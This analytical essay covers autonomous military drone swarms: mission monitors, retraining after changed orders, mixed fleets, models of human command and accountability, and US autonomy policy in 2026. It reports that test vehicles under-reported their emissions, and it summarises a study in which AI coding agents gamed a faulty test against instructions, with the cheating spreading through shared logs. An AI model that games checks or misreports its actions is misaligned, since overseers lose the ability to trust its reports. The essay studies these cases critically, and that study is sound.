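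These figures show that the design works against the faults it was built for. Kekatos and colleagues say that they do not measure accuracy in real operations. Vehicles also reported their own actions truthfully in the main tests. In a side experiment, vehicles that had emitted 1,200 bytes reported only 800, and the system needed an independent radio sensor to detect the false reports.

A lost permission message can make an authorised entry look like a breach, whereas a lost report can only hide a breach of the budget. Kekatos and colleagues treat a breach of the authorisation rule as final whatever further evidence arrives, but by their own definition, evidence of a prior approval would overturn it. Their tests on a lawful mission produced no false breaches, but the faults tested were a lost observation and a jammed vehicle, not a lost approval. The monitor should therefore also report "unknown"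 when an approval might be missing.

Designers also have to decide how long a silence must last before it counts as a fault. With a limit of 2 seconds, the system raised about three false warnings per mission. With 5 seconds, it raised one every two missions and took about 4 seconds to detect jamming. With 10 seconds, it raised none but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. Under heavy jamming, most answers may be "unknown" whatever the limit, so the order should include instructions for that case. At the bridge, for example, the drones could stop drawing on the emissions reserve.

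### When the order changes

Suppose the commander learns at 0700 that the enemy may cross the river upstream, and orders the drones to leave sector A and watch the river. An engineer can change a script's search area in a minute or two, though the script may need a new condition to recognise boats. Someone also has to delete the mission monitor's rule that a drone must stay over sector A. Otherwise, the monitor will report a breach when the drones leave the sector as ordered.

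How much work a learned policy needs depends on the change. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists options ranging from using the policy as it is, to giving it extra information or some further training, to retraining it completely.

New tasks of a familiar kind may need no retraining. In *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026), three simulated robots started with five targets that required different skills, and a new target appeared each time they finished one, until they had visited ten. A policy trained without new targets completed 84.2 per cent of 1,000 missions, compared with 84.1 per cent for one trained with them. However, the policy could handle only five targets at a time, so a commander could replace a finished task but not add a sixth.

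Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, avoid that limit by giving each objective its own small policy. The policies bid for control of the agent, and the highest bidder chooses its actions for a fixed number of steps. A policy loses points for bidding, so it should bid high only when control is worth a lot to it. For example, keeping a column in view might be worth 8 points to one policy, and continuing a routine search 2 points to another. If the winner loses half a point for each unit it bids, the first policy can bid up to 16 without a net loss, and the second only up to 4. The system removes a policy when its objective is cancelled and adds a copy of the policy when a similar objective appears.

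This approach did substantially better than a single large policy in two video games and a simple delivery task. It also lets an operator see which objective is controlling the agent at any moment. But the experiments involved one agent pursuing objectives of the same type. Watching another road would be another objective of that type, while withdrawing without being seen probably wouldn't.

#### Changing the commander's priorities

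A new order may keep the task and change what matters most. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, tried to train a policy that a commander could redirect in this way. In his simulation, 25 drones had to reach a defended objective. The reward combined five quantities:

r = w₁·progress + w₂·survival + w₃·enemy losses + w₄·time + w₅·risk

The weights w represented the commander's intent. Training used a different random set of weights in each run, so that the policy would learn to respond to whatever weights it received.

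In the main test, policies trained this way completed between 0 and 4 per cent of missions. Jiang also gave one policy four different intents, and it did not complete the mission under any of them. Its behaviour also barely changed with the intent. It destroyed 76 per cent of the enemy's assets when the intent put enemy losses first, and 78 per cent under balanced weights.

Jiang's explanation is that learning to serve many intents takes longer than learning to serve one, and the reward was still rising when training stopped, so more training might have helped. Möbius's agent behaved differently under different stated objectives, so the approach can work. But a unit can't assume that a policy will follow a new intent just because the policy takes intent as an input.

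#### The same order in harder conditions

A policy may fail when the situation changes, even if the order stays the same. In *Brittle by Design?*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) trained software to coordinate a simulated fleet of firefighting aircraft. They used an easier scenario (Palisades) and a harder one (Pyrenees), with the same aircraft and tactics in both.

| Coordinator | Fires contained, Palisades | Fires contained, Pyrenees |
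|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule for each type of aircraft | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The coordinator trained on the Palisades scenario was excellent there but little better than chance in the Pyrenees. The one trained in the Pyrenees, the harder scenario, kept most of its advantage on Palisades. A coordinator trained on both at once, with the same total number of practice runs, matched each specialist in its own scenario.

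Training the coordinator on one scenario and then the other gave worse results, possibly because it partly forgot the first. Engineers who retrain the bridge drones to watch the river should therefore keep training them on the bridge too, in case the commander changes the order back.

Retraining can also disrupt the way drones cooperate. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a task in which one agent learns to signal which coloured landmark is the goal, and another learns what the signals mean. If the goal changes, their code may no longer fit, and they have to learn a new one together. Updating only some of the drones could therefore leave them misinterpreting one another's signals.

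### Units out of contact

*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) notes that centrally controlled swarms are vulnerable when units miss updates. In its alternative, every unit is responsible for the whole area and shares where it has been and where it plans to go. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) reports that some recent methods for mapping with several drones still have no way to keep them coordinated during a communications outage.

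Jiang tested how drones perform when links between them fail. A simple scripted controller, which flew towards the objective and away from threats and other drones, succeeded in every run, even with three-quarters of the links cut. A learned policy trained with failing links succeeded in 35 per cent of runs with no links cut and 62 per cent with three-quarters cut. About the same share of drones survived under both, so the scripted controller didn't succeed by sacrificing more of them.

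Surprisingly, the learned policy did better with fewer links. Jiang suggests that practising with failing links taught each drone to act more decisively alone. The pattern held in a repeat with new training runs, where the policy's success rate rose from 71 to 89 per cent with fewer links, although the figures varied a lot between batches. The script's perfect record also partly reflects the task, in which a drone could do its part by flying to the objective. Covering a sector that another drone has left depends much more on communication.

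No drone in that experiment missed a change to its order. Suppose the order at 0700 also extends zone Red by 2 kilometres. Drone 4 is behind a ridge and doesn't receive the message, so it correctly follows its old order and flies into the new part of the zone. Its shield doesn't stop it because the shield still uses the old border.

If orders are numbered and each drone reports the number of its current order, the ground station can see which drones are out of date as soon as they reconnect. Drones can also pass orders to each other. In *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024), robots broadcast updates to their neighbours, which update their own copies and broadcast them again. Drone 2 could give drone 4 the new border when the two came within range of each other, even if drone 4 still couldn't reach the station.

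The commander could instead have the drones switch to the new order only after every drone has confirmed it. That avoids a mixture of old and new orders, but one jammed drone would hold up the other three.

It is safer to make permissions expire and keep prohibitions in force, because a drone that misses a new prohibition may cross a border, while one that misses a new permission only loses an opportunity. If permission to fly within 5 kilometres of zone Red lapsed every 15 minutes unless the station renewed it, drone 4 would soon withdraw from the border without receiving the new order. This shortens the period of risk but doesn't eliminate the risk. It also lets the enemy clear drones from the border by jamming their radios, so the commander has to decide which danger is worse.

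The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, if communications failed, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* has since replaced that version.

### Fleets whose policies were trained separately

Drones that train together can develop habits that drones trained elsewhere can't interpret. Suppose one manufacturer's drones learn that a partner flying a tight circle is about to return to charge, so they move to cover its sector. Another manufacturer's drone hasn't learned this signal and stays where it is. Both drones may still perform perfectly with partners from their own manufacturer.

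Researchers test for private habits by comparing policies' scores with their training partners and with partners from other training runs. If two manufacturers' drones complete 90 per cent of missions in matching pairs but 40 per cent in mixed pairs, private habits may account for much of the gap. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents with a 100 per cent win rate among themselves could fall to 0 per cent with new teammates. In the paper's own mixed-team task, however, a simple training method coped with new teammates about as well as a more complicated one designed for the purpose.

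*AT-Drone* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired drones running learned policies with unfamiliar partners to chase moving targets. Some partners followed simple scripts, some flocked, and others had learned separately. As the tasks got harder, success rates fell, and the learned policies dropped further behind policies trained for those partners. With a mixture of all the partners, the collision rate of the researchers' own method rose from 17 per cent in an easy setting to 38 per cent in the hardest. The team also flew small real drones in a 3.6 by 5 metre area. These tests can't establish how a military fleet would perform, but the collisions are a good reason to keep basic separation rules outside the learned policies.

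Manufacturers could reduce the problem by agreeing on how to train their units. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) studied Other-Play, a training method meant to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. They built 22 versions with different technical details and kept the 11 whose agents played a cooperative game well enough with their own partners. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together on average, negligibly below the 4.89 for agents from separate training runs of the same version.

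An alliance might therefore agree on a training method without requiring everyone to use identical software. But one team built all 22 versions, using the same basic learning algorithm, and tested them in one game. Software from rival manufacturers would probably differ more. For anything important, such as leaving a sector, drones should also send an explicit message in a shared format, so that nobody has to infer the meaning of a circling movement. The force should then test the mixtures of drones it plans to fly.

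### When agents copy one another

Learned agents can also change one another's behaviour during a task. The clearest evidence comes from 17 programming experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Each agent had to solve a problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

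In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

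Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Import AI (2026) describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents were working on open problems. One found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the exploit spread through a shared library and later through messages. Other agents eventually challenged it, but according to Vaid they lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

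These results apply only partly to drones. Vaid's agents were language models that could read and copy one another's code. A flying policy that receives only positions and camera images cannot read its neighbours' code, although it may still react badly to what they do. Language models that plan missions, like those in Kekatos's simulation, are much more like Vaid's agents. If one planner sends a drone across a corner of zone Red and the shared log records "column reported on time, task accepted", other planners might treat the shortcut as approved.

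The effect varied among language models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The habit didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't, but the figure was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights were fixed, so the experiments don't show whether copying would become permanent if engineers later trained models on the shared record.

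Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it was marked as accepted. A mission log should therefore not mark a task as accepted until the mission monitor has checked how the drones did it. If the method is unknown, the log should record it as "unknown".

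## How much discretion should machines be given, and who answers for the result?

Even if a mission log shows which drone broke an order, people still have to judge how much discretion the commander should have given it and who should answer for the result. Writers on military autonomy disagree mainly about when humans should exercise judgement. Some want an operator to watch the machine and step in if necessary, some want a person to approve each use of force, and others want people to do most of their thinking before the mission starts.

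The drones at the bridge carry only cameras, but their mistakes could still kill people. If one reports a bus as a troop carrier, the reserve company may fire on the bus.

### Close supervision

"Meaningful human control" is a popular standard for the responsible use of autonomous weapons, though it has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Most definitions also require that operators have training, clear information and enough time to act, that the system behaves predictably, and that an accountability framework covers it from design to retirement.

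The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, because users struggle to anticipate and limit the effects of such weapons.

Hepworth and colleagues object that close supervision wastes the advantages of autonomy. An operator who has to follow every action slows the machine down, and an enemy can jam the radio link that supervision depends on. This is a good argument against supervising a drone's every turn, but a weaker one against supervising the use of force, since a machine could choose its own route and still wait for a person before firing. Their own definition of control doesn't require steering the machine remotely, so the disagreement is partly about what "control" means. The UN's expert group on autonomous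 weapons has already moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could allow looser supervision in some settings than in others.

### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" in place of control. The commander states an intent, and the machine acts on it with disciplined initiative inside limits that engineers have tested. The machine may also delegate parts of its task to other machines.

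A fictional mission illustrates the idea. A soldier needs urgent surgery, but enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so the commander sends an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast, exposed one, a partly covered track, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the track, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only usable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

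Based on this story, Hepworth and colleagues raise four of Bunker's ratings of how far machines can meet the principles of mission command.

| Principle | Bunker's rating | Revised rating | Reason for the revised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but it can't trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes | The machine can have a working model of the mission and its limits |
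| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent gives the machine's planning its goals and limits |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders set goals without fixing the method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle worked out the detour itself |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A machine can calculate risks and compare options |

The story makes the proposal clear but isn't evidence that a real vehicle could do any of this. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers measure how well people understand machines, but nobody has measured or even defined a machine's understanding of people. That makes the "yes" for shared understanding hard to check. Jiang's simulated drones, whose behaviour barely changed when their intent changed, would probably not get a "yes" for commander's intent.

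In the fallen tree example, the commander told the vehicle to notify them of a long detour but didn't say whether it had to wait for an answer. A human driver out of contact would probably have gone ahead, as U.S. Army doctrine advises. But if the detour had led into a minefield, investigators would want to know whether the 5 per cent threshold was a reason to report or a limit on the vehicle's authority. Commanders can avoid this ambiguity by adding a sentence such as "if you can't reach me, accept any detour up to 15 per cent".

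Soldiers may also see initiative where there is none. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers treat it like a loyal dog, but it follows the sergeant because a quirk in its reward function favours familiar data. A commander who made the same mistake might give the vehicle more freedom than its testing justified.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is always a chain of responsibility, because people always make the decisions that lead to a machine's deployment. They would rely on the whole unit's controls and norms instead of one operator's ability to intervene. That fits the way armies work, but if 30 people contributed to a failure, an inquiry still has to work out which of them should have acted differently.

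### Directions written in advance

Devitt (2023), in an earlier chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Responsible people would decide in advance, with expert advice and without time pressure, what autonomous systems may do in future situations.

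Devitt says live supervision is difficult when one person is responsible for many machines at once, when the machines act too fast to follow, and when they act so slowly that attention drifts, as on a long underwater patrol. Simulation can help by letting commanders watch a cyber defence in slow motion or a long voyage sped up. For a swarm, engineers could run many risky situations quickly and show the commander the range of results.

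At the bridge, the battalion commander could review several simulated two-hour watches in ten minutes each. After seeing a column disappear into zone Red, the commander might add an instruction: "Don't follow. Report its last position and wait where the road comes out." The drones would then have a rule for this situation, in which the original script made them shuttle back and forth at the border.

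Watching simulations can also affect a commander's responsibility. Devitt uses an account in which people are morally responsible for a decision if they made it freely, had the necessary knowledge and ability, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Legal responsibility requires that a person directs the system's activities and is accountable for its behaviour. A commander who has seen the drones handle a situation badly in simulation, and sends them anyway, can't easily claim the result was unforeseeable.

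The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient's directive mainly affects the patient, while a commander's may affect civilians who had no say in it. Doctors can also notice that a directive doesn't fit the case in front of them, but software may apply it regardless. An enemy would also look for gaps in the directive, which an illness doesn't do. An advance directive is a list of prepared alternatives, and Shattuck and Woods found such alternatives inadequate when something unforeseen happens. It therefore needs a safe default for everything it leaves out. Devitt offers a method for developing such directives, but leaves the specific legal requirements, prohibitions and limits to be set for each deployment.

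### Approving each strike

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the U.S. National Defense University have changed their emphasis as the technology has advanced. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they said that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences. They proposed giving software more freedom to gather and sort intelligence but requiring immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. They accepted the resulting delay because people could use it to judge whether an attack was lawful and proportionate.

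*Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense in May 2026, argues that it is wrong to rely on human approval of lethal force, because by the time a person sees the request, software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving few real choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the machines' speed. The paper instead proposes building the commander's intent into the software and having doctrine define how much human involvement there should be and of what kind.

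Final approval can come too late. Suppose a learned manager sends all four drones to sector A and then asks an operator to confirm a truck it has found there. Sector B stays unwatched whatever the operator answers.

Their remedy depends on translating intent into software, which is much easier for a border than for a priority. They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Slowly changing elements such as intent have low frequencies f, and quick reactions have high ones. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each part to produce the governed behaviour S(f). In its simplest form, this would be

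S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The speed of an action is a poor guide to whether it serves the intent. Turning back from zone Red is quick and enforces a permanent limit, while following a decoy for an hour is slow and defeats the purpose of the watch. Annett and Giordano let the weights vary with context, so most of the difficulty is in deciding how to vary them. They don't report a test of the model.

Their earlier plan included field supervisors who stay in real-time contact and can override the system. Hepworth's objection about jamming applies to that plan, but not to limits built into a drone, which still work when it loses radio contact. Forces could combine the two by keeping the built-in limits on at all times and barring a weapon from attacking a new target while it is out of contact.

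### What the evidence from Ukraine consists of

Human approval can become a formality if machines find targets faster than people can examine them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that this is a danger in Ukraine. It reports that Avengers, an AI system that analyses drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still confirm the targets and allocate weapons, and Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for human judgement but does not replace that judgement.

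Whether 12,000 detections are too many to review depends on the number of reviewers, which the article doesn't give. If the detections arrived evenly, one analyst on duty day and night would have about 50 seconds for each, and twenty sharing the work would have nearly 17 minutes. Some detections also need little attention because nobody plans to attack them.

The article doesn't report how long reviews take, how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions, or how many approvals were mistaken. It raises "rubber-stamping" as a question about Ukraine, and says that observers have already seen it in other conflicts, including Gaza. Its conclusion that Ukraine is empirical evidence of declining human oversight is therefore stronger than its data. The risk is still real. In the U.S. Army War College game described earlier, a player defended a bad plan because it came from a machine, even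 without thousands of others waiting for review.

A force could measure the problem by adding known false targets to those its reviewers check and recording how many they reject. If they reject 95 of 100 on a quiet day but 40 of 100 during an offensive, their approval is no longer much of a safeguard.

Ukraine has openly given some machines more freedom. The Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. That is plausible, because the targets are unmanned and the defenders have only moments to act. In the other much-cited case, people remotely controlled the ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days, so it isn't evidence about autonomy.

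The article recommends that, for each type of mission, a force should state where humans make decisions, why, and what it gives up in speed and safety. This is more useful than requiring a "human in the loop" everywhere, because the force has to put its choice in writing and someone has to defend it.

### Tracing responsibility through a hybrid

U.S. Army doctrine holds commanders accountable whatever they delegate. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* applies the same principle to machines, so a commander can delegate control to one but keeps command and all responsibility for the mission. An inquiry can therefore start with the commander, but the principle doesn't identify the mistake. Under Devitt's conditions, an accountable commander still isn't blameworthy for something they could not have foreseen.

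| Part of the hybrid | Who made the decisions | What investigators can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The commander and whoever translated it | The order, the translation and the back brief |
| Written rule | Its author and the officer who approved it | The text, version and date of approval |
| Learned policy | Those who chose the reward, built the training scenarios and accepted the test results | The reward, the scenarios and the test record |
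| Join between rule and policy | Often nobody in particular | Tests of the complete system and a log of what passed between its parts |

Suppose the enemy arrives by boat and the drones report nothing. If a script controlled the drones, investigators will find the word "vehicle" in one of its conditions. The script's author left out boats, and the approver accepted the omission.

A learned policy has no such line, so the investigators have to check whether the reward counted boats, whether boats appeared in training, and whether anyone tested for them. If the test record shows the policy missed half the boats, whoever accepted it knew or should have known. If the tests included no boats, the person who decided what to test is at fault.

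A policy can fail despite a good test record. One that has passed 200 boat tests in a row could still miss up to about 1.5 per cent of boats, at 95 per cent confidence. Whoever accepted the policy on that record also accepted that risk, and should have told the commander about it.

### When the failure is at the join

A hybrid can fail even though each part does what its designers promised. By the earlier calculation for the bridge, a drone should report anything with at least a 5 per cent chance of being the enemy. Suppose a written rule applies that threshold to a learned policy's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The policy's engineers trained it to score enemy columns higher than farm traffic, and it does so reliably, but they never checked whether a score of 0.05 meant a 5 per cent chance. In fog, images that score 0.03 show the enemy 30 per cent of the time. When a column approaches through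 fog and the policy scores it at 0.03, the drone sends no report.

Suppose a warning is missed because a score was treated as a probability, perhaps without anyone consciously deciding to do so. The person who wrote the rule chose the right threshold, the policy passed its tests, and the commander read "report anything with a 5 per cent chance of being the enemy" in the back brief and agreed. Everyone involved can produce a record of having done their job, but the commander is still accountable for the missed warning, which they had no reasonable way to foresee.

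Annett and Giordano's 2025 article describes an accountability chain in which designers, commanders and operators each have a part. When a force combines rules with a learned optimiser, it should go further and name one person who takes formal responsibility for the complete system. That person would have the engineers compare the optimiser's scores with actual results under the fog of war, log every score beside the rule's decision, and repeat the tests whenever the rules or the optimiser change.

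The commander should get a short statement of the conditions the tests covered. If the statement excludes fog and the commander relies on the drones in fog anyway, the commander is responsible for that decision. If nobody gave them the statement, the failure lies with the people who supplied and approved the system.

Software updates from a supplier can create the same problem after testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An investigator would then at least know which version was in use.

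### Rules and institutions in December 2026

The main U.S. rule is Directive 3000.09. Its latest published version, from January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

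Lawfare explains that the directive, which people often misread as a ban, neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, but sets out when one needs an extra review before development. Critics consider this too weak. Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is, and that senior officials can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

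The bridge drones are unarmed, so they don't meet the definition, even if their reports lead directly to an attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

On 5 June 2026, a White House memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties, but doesn't address who answers for an autonomous weapon's mistakes.

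Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them. The revision says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and that ethical guidelines are necessary, but it doesn't provide any. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. It was describing current practice, so its reply is compatible with a doctrine that describes a possible future.

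Suppliers have tried to set their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be allowed any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, AP reports. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

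#### A proposed command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced plans for a U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the armed forces and industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly. The quoted parts of the memo don't cover how much discretion those systems should have.

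The command doesn't exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president could create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and some of its planned budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests, which could make one organisation responsible for testing complete hybrids. Support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

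#### International rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The UN's expert group has a mandate to formulate elements of an international instrument, but the mandate leaves open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.
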